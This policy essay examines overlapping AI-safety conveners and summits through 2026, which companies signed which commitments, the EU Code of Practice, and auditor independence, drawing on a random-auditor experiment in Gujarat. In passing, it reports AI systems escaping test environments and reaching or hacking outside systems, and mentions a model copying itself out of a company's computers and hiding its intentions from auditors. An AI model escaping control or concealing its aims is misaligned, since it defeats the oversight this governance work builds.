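Some conveners overlap, working on the same problem without competing for members. The British, South Korean, French and Indian governments held AI summits one after another between 2023 and 2026, and a developer that signed a pledge at one could sign another at the next. Rival conveners, like those behind the two forest labels, want the same members on different terms. Overlapping conveners can become rivals if a developer starts using its signature with one as an excuse for refusing to sign with another.

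Overlapping conveners are less likely to start a race to the weakest terms, but they can waste a lot of effort. A developer may negotiate the same point several times, receive conflicting requests, and find that nobody is checking what it promised earlier. But a second convener may succeed where the first fails.

### What a spare convener is worth

Suppose each convener has a 40% chance of getting a workable agreement. If two try independently, both fail 36% of the time, so the chance of at least one agreement is 64%.

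Failures are rarely independent, though. Suppose there is a 30% chance of something that would stop any convener, such as the US government telling companies not to sign. If one convener still succeeds 40% of the time overall, the chance that at least one of two succeeds is now only 57%. A second convener may also make the first less likely to succeed, because developers save concessions for the later talks. It would take a large drop to cancel the benefit of a second convener. In the independent case, each convener's chance would have to fall from 40% to below about 23% before two did worse than one.

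The calculation leaves out the quality of the agreement and the staff time the talks take. Every negotiation occupies the same few safety specialists and lawyers at each company, and a small developer has fewer of them than Google.

Peacemakers have long worked alongside other mediators in the same conflict. Crocker, Hampson and Aall (2004), in *The Mediator's Environment*, cite a count of about 400 mediation attempts in the Balkans after war began there in the early 1990s. They think having several mediators can help because each has access to different people at different times. For example, a private group may be able to talk to rebels who refuse to meet governments, while a powerful state can put pressure on parties that ignore private groups.

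They also describe four problems. Mediators may send mixed messages about which talks have international support. The parties may forum-shop for a mediator who favors them. Useful knowledge gets lost when one mediator takes over from another. Each mediator can blame the others for failure. *The Shifting Sands of Peacemaking* adds that competing mediators can prolong a conflict by letting the parties resist compromises they would otherwise have to make.

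In the introduction to their collection *Herding Cats* (1999), Crocker, Hampson and Aall distinguish mediators who work one after another from those who work at the same time. They add a third type, the "composite" mediator, such as the United Nations, whose member states each have their own aims. The AI summits mostly followed one another, while the White House and the French president were active at the same time in autumn 2026.

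*Herding Cats* describes two conflicts that had very different outcomes. In Mozambique, the Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic group in Rome with contacts among the rebels, hosted the talks that led to peace in 1992. The United Nations then sent peacekeepers to supervise the agreement, which Sant'Egidio could not have done. In 1997, Sant'Egidio held secret talks in Rome between Burundi's government and a rebel movement while Julius Nyerere, the former president of Tanzania, was the region's official mediator. This gave parties that were not in Rome good reason to doubt that the official talks were the ones that mattered.

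These cases are more useful for explaining how multiparty mediation succeeds or fails than for estimating how often it does. Crocker and his co-editors chose them for what they could teach about such mediation, so the collection has no comparison group of conflicts with a single mediator. It also relies on accounts by people who worked on the conflicts, who may see their own part more favorably than others would.

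### Counting the mediators

Böhmelt (2011), in *Disaggregating Mediations*, argues that a coalition of mediators becomes more effective as it grows, up to a point, and then less effective. This could happen if, for example, each mediator added 10 points of benefit by bringing money or contacts, but coordinating each pair of mediators took away 2 points. Three mediators would form three pairs, for a net benefit of 24 points. Five would form ten pairs and produce 30. Eight would form 28 pairs and produce 24, and eleven would produce no net benefit.

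Menninga (2019), in *Multiparty mediation in civil war*, expected more mediators to reduce the chance of successful mediation and a more diverse group to increase it, and found that number and diversity did have opposite effects. By this reasoning, a sixth government would add little to an AI summit that already had five, while an independent testing laboratory might add more.

Hard disputes attract more mediators, which complicates both findings. Menninga also found that more mediators take part as battle deaths rise. Suppose each extra mediator raises the chance of a settlement by 5 percentage points. An easy dispute has one mediator and settles 50% of the time. A hard one would settle 20% of the time with one mediator, but it attracts four and so settles 35% of the time. A researcher who compared the 35% with the 50% would conclude that the extra mediators did harm, even though each had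 helped.

Correcting for this is difficult. Böhmelt (2012), in *Why many cooks if they can spoil the broth?*, used data from 1950 to 2000 and found that the factors that lead to mediation by a coalition differ from those that lead to mediation by one party. A correction that works for single mediators may therefore fail for coalitions.

Böhmelt (2013), in *Failing to succeed?*, argues that early attempts at mediation are less likely to succeed, but that the odds improve after enough attempts. That would be encouraging for a series of AI summits that started badly. But later attempts also come when the dispute is older, so the parties may settle because they are tired of it rather than because the earlier attempts helped.

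### Delay inside one committee

Delay is easier to measure in standards bodies, which keep dated records of every draft. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) studied the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write many of the internet's technical standards. Its committees decide by "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants.

The IETF uses the same process to publish standards, which it endorses, and documents that only offer information or describe an experiment. A slow chairman or a backlog of reviews delays both, but companies have little reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to estimate how long a proposal would take without a commercial fight.

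His sample contained 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003, and he measured the days from a draft's first submission to its last revision. Standards took 774 days on average, compared with 595 for the unendorsed documents. He measured commercial interest by the share of organizations on each committee's email list that had .com or .net addresses, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point in this share added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, after allowing for the delays in unendorsed documents. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 percentage points in the 1990s, which implies roughly eight extra months for a typical standard.

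Some delay is useful, because designs improve while a standards committee argues. In Simcoe's model, talks last too long only if a company gains privately from having its own design chosen and the winner can't cheaply compensate the losers. Standards bodies often restrict payments between members, partly for fear of competition law. Simcoe also found that standards proposed by academics and non-profits took three to six months longer, perhaps because their authors were less able or willing to make concessions.

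The IETF had very few competitors, so the study does not show that more forums cause more delay. Within the IETF, an advisory board approved each new committee, partly to prevent forum shopping and overlapping work. Simcoe mentions that separate forums might reduce conflict by letting companies with competing technologies develop them separately. The conflict would then continue outside the committee, between two standards.

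AI conveners have mostly avoided long delays because summits have fixed dates. The talks cannot run on for an extra eight months, so negotiators make disputed clauses vaguer or drop them. An open-ended process would be slower but could settle more. Farrell and Simcoe, in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, suggest a compromise in which a neutral party breaks deadlocks, even though it knows no more than anyone else about which proposal is best. This would suit a choice between two scales for reporting incidents, where having one scale matters more than having the better one, but it would be a poor way to decide how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

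### The two homes of HTML

In 2004, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body, was working on a stricter successor to HTML, the language of web pages. The successor would not have been compatible with existing pages. At a workshop that June, the browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and the participants voted against it. Within days, people from Apple, Mozilla and Opera started their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

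The browser makers had judged the market better than the W3C. In 2007, the W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft as the starting point for its next version of HTML, and it later abandoned the incompatible successor. Without the WHATWG, the web might have been held back for several more years, so the second group was valuable as insurance.

Most of the duplication came later. The two groups cooperated for some years but separated again around 2012. The W3C wanted to finish numbered versions that companies could cite and that came with patent promises from its members. The WHATWG preferred a single text that it could update continuously. For the next seven years, each published its own, nearly identical version of HTML, and programmers had to decide which to trust where the details differed.

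The groups settled their dispute in May 2019 by agreeing that the WHATWG would write the HTML standard and the related DOM standard. The W3C would stop publishing its own versions but could help certify the WHATWG's text by reviewing and endorsing snapshots of it. By then, the WHATWG had its own patent policy and a steering group run by Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, so the W3C had lost much of its advantage.

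The W3C had little choice but to accept the WHATWG's text, because browsers followed it and a standard that no browser follows is useless. If a browser maker misreads the HTML standard, web pages break and users complain, but OpenAI can sign two texts with different rules on outside testing and its models will still run. Duplicate AI agreements may therefore last much longer than duplicate versions of HTML did.

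### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British government held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. All 28 governments present signed a declaration on the risks of AI, and several developers agreed to let Britain's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four major developers that had made this promise had yet to give the institute access before a release. The institute did later test some models before release, including a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both in late 2024.

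The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a different promise rather than repairing the earlier one. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which 16 companies accepted. They agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" when assessing risks, for example those by independent evaluators or their home governments. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, so an American developer could satisfy this clause without showing the British institute anything.

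Much of the Seoul text repeated earlier commitments. One paragraph lists eight "best practices" that match, almost item by item, the eight promises companies had made to the White House ten months earlier. Seven of the 16 Seoul signatories had made those promises at the first signing in 2023, so little in this part of the agreement was new to them.

The thresholds were new. Each company undertook to do four things:

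- Define the level at which a severe risk from its model would become intolerable, with examples.
- Explain how it would keep the risk below that level.
- Set out what it would do if a model reached the level, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all.
- Publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

This was more demanding than anything in the White House text, but each company would decide for itself exactly what it was promising. The signatories were to seek input on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate, but nobody had to approve the result. They could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

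### How far companies kept the Seoul promises

The deadline made one part of the agreement easy to check. In March 2025, a month after the French summit, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 developers with published frontier safety policies. Ten were among the original 16 signatories, though one of these, xAI, had published only a draft. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) were not on METR's list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such policies before the Seoul summit, so the summit doesn't fully explain even the policies that met the deadline. It probably had more influence on Amazon, Cohere and G42, which published theirs shortly before the French summit began.

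*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that leading developers' frameworks contain firm commitments to stop or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and that they specify who decides. But each developer sets its own triggers. Mengesha also points out that Anthropic allows for lowering its safeguards if another developer passes a dangerous threshold without them. Without a common limit, one developer's failure to apply safeguards can therefore lead another to lower its own.

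The promise of public transparency was harder to judge because the Seoul text sets no time limit for publishing test results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

Most of the large developers wrote the documents they had promised. It is much less certain that they would stop at their own thresholds, because that depends on tests the companies largely run themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report commissioned at Bletchley, told reporters at the time that the promises would need regulation behind them.

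### What changed with the host

The summits' names roughly reflect their agendas. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Companies were due to present their safety frameworks at the French meeting, but the host had other priorities. The meeting's final statement dealt mainly with access to AI, sustainability and work. It noted the earlier voluntary commitments without reviewing whether anyone had kept them. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign it. This was the kind of failed handoff that Crocker and colleagues describe, since the hosts in Seoul had set companies a task that was due at another host's meeting.

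In Delhi, leading developers and several Indian companies promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and local settings. These promises could help a country whose people speak hundreds of languages, and a British host might not have asked for them, but they did not strengthen the thresholds from Seoul.

The host alone does not determine the agenda. French president Emmanuel Macron hosted three meetings on AI in less than two years, and their subjects differed. The first, in February 2025, gave little attention to catastrophic risks. At the second, the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, leaders discussed supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The third produced the Paris Call, which is almost entirely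 about safety. Since Macron convened all three, the change of subject must have had another cause, most likely the series of accidents in 2026 in which AI systems got out of their test environments.

Even a single host can overlook earlier work. Tanner and colleagues note that G7 officials updated the Hiroshima process, under which developers report how they manage risk, only a month before the Évian summit. The leaders' texts did not mention it.

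### The crowded summer of 2026

By the middle of 2026, AI had many conveners. Within about six weeks, the G7 met in Évian, all 193 members of the United Nations took part in a new dialogue on AI in Geneva, and the UN's telecommunications agency held a summit in the same city. China was preparing to host another in Shanghai. Some companies appeared repeatedly. The telecommunications agency also launched a commission of about 44 members, including Jack Clark of Anthropic and executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

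Most of these bodies overlapped without competing for signatories, but two others look more like rivals. At the Shanghai meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. The United States and 34 other countries signed a statement under Pax Silica, an American initiative on the supply of chips and minerals. Several experts at a discussion organized by Tanner's group worried that the two would deepen the division between American and Chinese camps.

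Duplication can also occur within one government. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. In June 2026, an executive order set up a separate voluntary arrangement, led by the Treasury and two security agencies, under which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether this arrangement would be linked to the Center's agreements. A developer might have to show the same model to the government twice, while the Center and the agencies each assumed that the other was checking it for dangers.

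Two offices can provide insurance if each does a complete check, but they provide much less if each does half a check and relies on the other for the rest. This is a practical risk because the order does not specify what the government should test for during the 30 days.

### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission published a short appeal to companies, governments and the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the prime minister of Norway first among the signatories. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign. That week Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said he wanted to broker a global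 agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. Governments that hope to draft their own agreement may be reluctant to sign one written by others.

The Paris Call followed seven weeks later, and both companies and governments signed it. The table compares the wording on limits, testing and accidents across the six texts in this series. The Bletchley entry includes the developers' separate promise on testing.

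| Text | Risk thresholds | Outside testing | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | None | Some developers will let a government institute test models before release | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Each company sets its own and will not exceed it | Companies consider outside results "as appropriate" | A general promise to work towards sharing information |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | None | None |
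| Delhi, February 2026 | None | Better tests across languages and settings | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | A possible international body would convene states when a model crosses one | Mandatory before release | Governments should share reports of serious incidents |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | None | Developers support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Signatories recognize the value of common categories and timely sharing |

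Successive texts in the series dropped, restored or changed earlier provisions instead of steadily building on them. Thresholds were included in Seoul, left out at the next two summits, brought back in September 2026 as a task for a future institution, and left out again in November. Testing before release was first a promise, then a consideration, then a demand, and finally a qualified promise.

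The clearest addition is incident reporting. The Seoul companies promised only to work towards sharing information. The Dutch government's copy of the Paris Call covers reporting of serious cyberattacks, failures to control AI systems and early signs of serious harm, both among companies and between companies and governments. The signatories also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

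Under the Paris Call, developers also promise to have ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. The Paris Call doesn't specify when they should use them, whereas the Seoul commitments require signatories to say when they would stop. A company that kept both promises would have the means to stop and a rule for when to do so. The Paris Call recognizes the Seoul commitments as groundwork, but new signatories don't have to accept them.

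The clause on outside testing commits developers to support independent evaluation where appropriate, in proportion to the risk, and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that its existing practice is to refuse. Another clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognized, with independent evaluation. That obligation is serious only in countries that have such standards.

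The Call for Control was stricter largely because its signatories were asking others to act. When a prime minister demands mandatory testing of a company's models, the company has to find the time and staff. The difference between the two texts therefore doesn't show that Macron was a weaker convener than his Nordic counterparts, who had no companies to persuade.

Two conveners reached more governments than one. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list for Paris had also backed the Call for Control. The other four were France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, three of which were among the absentees Stanciuc had listed in September. But 15 countries that had signed in September, including Germany, Australia and Singapore, were not on the November list. Some may not have been invited, so their absence does not necessarily mean they objected to the text.

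### Whether a partial coalition can grow

The day after the signing, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French safety group, had complained that the Paris Call was too weak. The call contains no shared risk limits and no deadlines. It is weaker on both counts than Seoul, which at least gave companies a date for publishing their own limits.

Mengesha makes the best case for accepting an imperfect start. He considers a global agreement unrealistic while governments and companies mistrust one another. Smaller groups can begin with compatible procedures and connect them as trust grows. Their members need to know what the others would do in an emergency, such as a model copying itself out of a company's computers, but they don't need identical rules.

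He proposes a public registry of such plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies and governments would each file what would make them act and what they would do. The registry's staff would look for gaps, such as two companies that each expected the other to warn the government. He cites precedents from other fields. Nuclear regulators use an international scale for accidents, so they don't have to agree on what "serious" means while one is happening. Health ministries must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks within a fixed time.

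Mengesha acknowledges that companies might file plans they cannot or do not intend to carry out, and that regulated firms might influence which scenarios the panel includes. He answers that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, particularly if the participants need practice.

Whether a small coalition attracts new members depends on what members have to do. Suppose adopting a common scale for incidents costs a developer $2 million, and the developer gains $1 million for every other developer already using the scale. The second developer to adopt it would lose money, but once three developers use it, a fourth would gain $3 million for a cost of $2 million. Later developers would gain even more, so the convener's job is to recruit the first three.

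A limit on dangerous models works differently because it leaves developers in a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by staying out, no matter how many others have accepted the limit. The coalition therefore grows only if someone rewards members or penalizes outsiders.

The criticism of the Paris Call is therefore strongest on its lack of limits. This omission looks worse given an experiment that Mengesha cites. In games about avoiding a climate disaster, players cooperated much less when they did not know how much pollution would cause it, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Developers who each choose their own threshold are in a similar position.

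The Paris Call could be a useful start on incidents, even though it has no penalties. A few American states have already begun the same work. California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident so that reports from one state can be understood in the other. But someone still has to draft a common scale by a set date. The Paris Call's signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and they assigned no one to do the drafting.

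So many conveners are available that an existing one could take the job. One expert in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues thought the United Nations should coordinate existing bodies instead of creating new frameworks. The UN's dialogue on AI next meets in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate covers no later meetings.

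## Whether AI developers pick the forum that asks least

Between May 2024 and November 2026, conveners offered AI developers at least four public texts on safety, some far more demanding than others. If developers were choosing the forum with the weakest requirements, companies that avoided the stricter texts should have signed the weaker ones.

| Company | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | EU Code, August 2025 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
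|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Refused | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The EU column follows the European Commission's August 2025 list, and the accord column follows Mascellino. For the Paris Call, the lists published by the Prime Minister of Canada on 9 November and the Dutch government on 10 November match for all ten companies. The Paris Call stayed open to new endorsements, so others may have joined after those dates.

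### Testing for the lightest terms

The EU Code is the strictest of the four. The Seoul commitments come next, because each company promised to set its own limits and not to exceed them. The accord and the Paris Call set no limits, and it is hard to say which is stricter. The accord calls for audits and a board committee, and the Paris Call for published test results and a way to shut models down.

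The signatures are inconsistent with every company ranking the texts in the same order and signing each one whose demands it could accept. If companies had done that, any company that signed a strict text would also have signed all the weaker ones. Google signed the accord but not the Paris Call, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the accord, so whichever text is stricter, one of the two companies signed it without signing the weaker one. Amazon fits even less well, since it signed the two most demanding texts and neither of the others.

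A company might instead use one signature as an excuse for refusing another. If so, few companies would have signed both 2026 texts. Of the eight American companies in the table, six signed the accord and three signed the Paris Call. If the two decisions were independent, about 2.25 companies would be expected to sign both (8 × 6/8 × 3/8), and two did. The overlap is about what chance would produce, although eight companies are too few to rule out some substitution.

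These tests don't rule out a weaker form of forum shopping, in which each company may have chosen the text that suited it best. The same clause can be much harder for one company to meet than for another. An outside audit, for example, is a smaller change for a company that already works with outside evaluators. But almost any set of signatures fits this explanation unless somebody separately measures how hard the clauses are for each company to meet.

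The Paris Call also reached companies that the earlier texts had missed. The other five on the Canadian list are Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. None of them had signed in Seoul, and only Domyn was on the Commission's 2025 list. For these companies, the alternative to a modest text was probably no commitment, so it posed little of the danger that a weak environmental label poses to a strict one.

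### Other reasons to sign or stay away

The US government joined the Paris meeting but did not sign the declaration, and American companies could have taken that as a hint not to sign either. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI fit this explanation because they signed in Washington but not in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both, so any pressure from Washington was not strong enough to stop them. Microsoft is the hardest to explain politically. It declined to sign a text that its president was promoting, with its chief executive in the room, and then signed one that the US government had stayed out of.

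Good relations with the host do not explain much either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whom Basu describes as a "MAGA bogeyman", signed even though Trump had rejected his call for a slower pace two weeks before the lunch. Being on bad terms with the president may even have been a reason to sign, since refusing would have given Amodei's critics another complaint. The host may have mattered more to xAI in November. French prosecutors had been investigating Elon Musk's social network X since 2025, including the output of xAI's chatbot Grok, and Musk might not have wanted to help Macron celebrate a success.

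Fear of lawsuits does not seem to explain which companies signed. Lawyers often advise against promises that a plaintiff could quote later, but OpenAI signed everything while facing a class action. So did Anthropic, which was about to sell shares to the public and whose leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports. Having public shareholders does not explain the split either, because Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the accord while Microsoft and Amazon did not.

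Some companies may not have signed the accord simply because they were not invited. All six signatories are American, and Mistral (based in Paris) and Cohere (Toronto) probably had no chance to sign at a White House lunch. Amazon's absence is less clear, because Jeff Bezos was at the lunch. But he does not run Amazon from day to day, so he may not have been there to commit the company. Stan quotes Mark Zuckerberg describing the accord as one "that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that its backers would have welcomed more signatories.

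It is harder to tell who had the chance to sign in Paris. In a post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone at the meeting. But the US Treasury Secretary attended and his government did not sign, so attending did not mean signing. Google and Meta may have stayed away, attended and refused to sign, or received no invitation. The declaration remains open, so if a company still has not signed by the spring of 2027, a missed invitation is unlikely to be the reason.

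A company's need to repair its reputation explains fairly well why Anthropic and OpenAI signed every agreement in the table. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a sponsor must concede more when users trust it less. Both companies had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems. On the day of the accord, according to Basu, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking. But Meta had also disclosed an incident, and it signed only the accord. Anthropic may also have signed everything simply because it favors stricter rules.

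Microsoft's lawyers and Google's public policy staff presumably know why their companies made opposite choices. Researchers would learn more from the drafts these staff received, and the dates the drafts arrived, than from further study of the signatures.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies' responses to the EU Code are more revealing, because several companies explained their decisions and because those that refuse the Code must still comply with the law behind it, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

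The Commission convened the drafting of the Code but had thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, write it. They revised it over several drafts, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl criticized as privileged access. The Commission and a board of member state representatives then endorsed the final text as an adequate way to show compliance.

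Signing has practical advantages. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, says that signatories can show compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods offer. The Commission told companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information. It must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting fines. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

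Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The second complaint is a sensible reason to refuse, because if the Code demands more than the law does, a signatory gives up arguments it might have won in court.

Whether refusing the Code saves a developer money depends on how much it raises the risk of a fine. Suppose that following the Code would cost Meta $100 million a year, and that following its own reading of the Act would cost $60 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so the maximum fine would be roughly $5 billion. Refusing would then save $40 million a year, which exceeds the expected increase in fines only if refusing raises the yearly chance of a maximum fine by less than 0.8 percentage points. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum,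 so refusing could save money even if it raised the chance of a fine by more than that.

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. xAI said publicly that it supported the work on safety, but it called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts would harm innovation. The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models, and it is demanding. For example, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the Commission's AI Office within five days and must usually bring in outside evaluators. A developer trying to avoid safety obligations would have signed the other two chapters instead. xAI seems more likely to have been trying to limit its exposure to copyright claims.

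By letting xAI sign one chapter, the Commission got a partial commitment from a company that might otherwise have refused altogether. But letting companies choose chapters can also lead some of them to commit to less. Suppose one company values the safety chapter at 3, the transparency chapter at −1 and the copyright chapter at −4. It would refuse the whole Code, which it values at −2, but would sign the safety chapter alone. A second company values the chapters at 3, −1 and −1. It would sign the whole Code for a gain of 1 if that were the only option, but it would gain 3 by signing only the safety chapter. If the convener offers the chapters separately, the first company signs one chapter instead of none, and the second signs one instead of three.

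In August 2025, xAI was the only company on the Commission's list that had signed just part of the Code, so the feared loss did not happen. The others on the list apparently thought signing in full was worthwhile. Google signed all three chapters even though it warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

Seven of the ten companies in the table accepted the most demanding text in full. This is mostly because of the law, since a developer that rejected the Code would have to persuade the Commission that its own way of complying with the Act was good enough. The Code therefore added less to a signatory's burden than its length suggests. A convener without a law behind it would probably get far fewer signatures for the same text.

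### Choosing the auditor

A developer can sign a fairly strict agreement and then look for a lenient auditor. Under the White House accord, each company selects and pays the outside firm that checks its controls. The accord does not specify what qualifications the firm needs. The firm can be either an "auditor" or an "evaluator", so one company might hire a large accounting firm while another hires a small laboratory that tests models.

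Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in *Fortune*, calls it a critical gap that the accord defines neither what makes an assessor independent nor how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same promise with audits of very different rigor. In one of her examples, a firm that helped design a developer's controls might later audit them. In another, a developer and its auditor might agree on a narrow scope, so that a favorable report leaves out the largest risks and customers mistake it for approval of the whole system.

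She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties before the work begins, and independent reviews of quality. She also wants assessors to be free to report unwelcome findings. She thinks a good audit needs two kinds of expertise, because people who test models know how an attack might unfold, while assurance professionals know how to check evidence and internal controls. An auditor from either background may miss things the other would catch.

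Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Tighter qualifications could bring her firm business and keep out some of its competitors, including non-profit laboratories that understand dangerous capabilities but hold no accreditation. But she describes accreditation as useful only "where appropriate" and asks for standards that smaller developers can afford. Her account of the missing definitions is easy to check against the one-page accord.

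Her remedies deal less with who should choose and pay the auditor. An accredited auditor still wants the client to hire it again next year. Suppose that a developer pays its auditor $2 million a year and would probably keep it for another five years. A harsh report would put $10 million in future fees at risk. If a lenient report has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the auditor $50 million in other business, the expected penalty is only $5 million, however well trained the auditor is.

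### Random auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator from 2009 to 2011, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

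They studied 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random 233 came under new rules, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

1. The experimenters assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers revisited a random sample of the factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
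4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Most reports under the old system were false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had therefore missed at least 52 of every 59 violations. Many of their readings fell just under the legal limit, which is where an auditor would put a reading invented to please a client.

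Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once were more truthful about the factories the experimenters had assigned them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In response, the factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

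This experiment is the strongest evidence available on the accord's third layer of control, and it is directly relevant to Desai's proposals. Gujarat already required its auditors to hold qualifications and certified them, yet most violations still went unreported. The experiment does not separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of central payment, repeat measurements and better pay, because the factories got all four changes together.

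Some of the conditions would be hard to reproduce in AI. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later, but a developer may have changed its model by then, so repeating an audit would require the developer to preserve the tested version. The law set a numerical limit on particulates, whereas the accord lets each company decide what counts as an adequate control. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is hiding its intentions, and a repeat test would not show which was right. The Gujarat regulator could also close a factory, which gave factories reason to cut pollution once it received accurate reports, whereas auditors under the accord report to the developer's own board.

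Random assignment also works better with a large pool. Hundreds of factories could share dozens of auditors, but there are only six signatories and perhaps a handful of firms able to examine a frontier model. Several of those firms may already work for a signatory. A central body would have to exclude such pairs before the draw, which might leave one or two candidates for each company. Even then, the developer would lose the power to dismiss an auditor for a harsh report, and that power was the main source of the trouble in Gujarat.

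Repeat checks are easier to introduce, because companies could keep choosing their own auditors. If a second team rechecked a random fifth of an audit's findings, an auditor who had softened one finding would have a 20% chance of being caught, and one who had softened five would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵). The government's AI task force could employ the second team. It seems a better choice than the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, which would be checking audits of its own founders.

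### Competing regulators or a single body

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that developers should be free to choose who sets their standards. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposes that government license several private bodies to oversee developers. A developer that opts in would have to satisfy its chosen body that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when the harm comes from a customer's misuse of its models. It would remain liable under other laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection.

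The bodies would compete on price, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball thinks that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that nobody knows enough about governing AI to pick one method in advance. He wants the bodies to oversee whole companies rather than particular models, because developers update their models constantly and any technical threshold soon goes out of date. The bodies could also pass safety information between rivals who might break competition law by sharing it directly.

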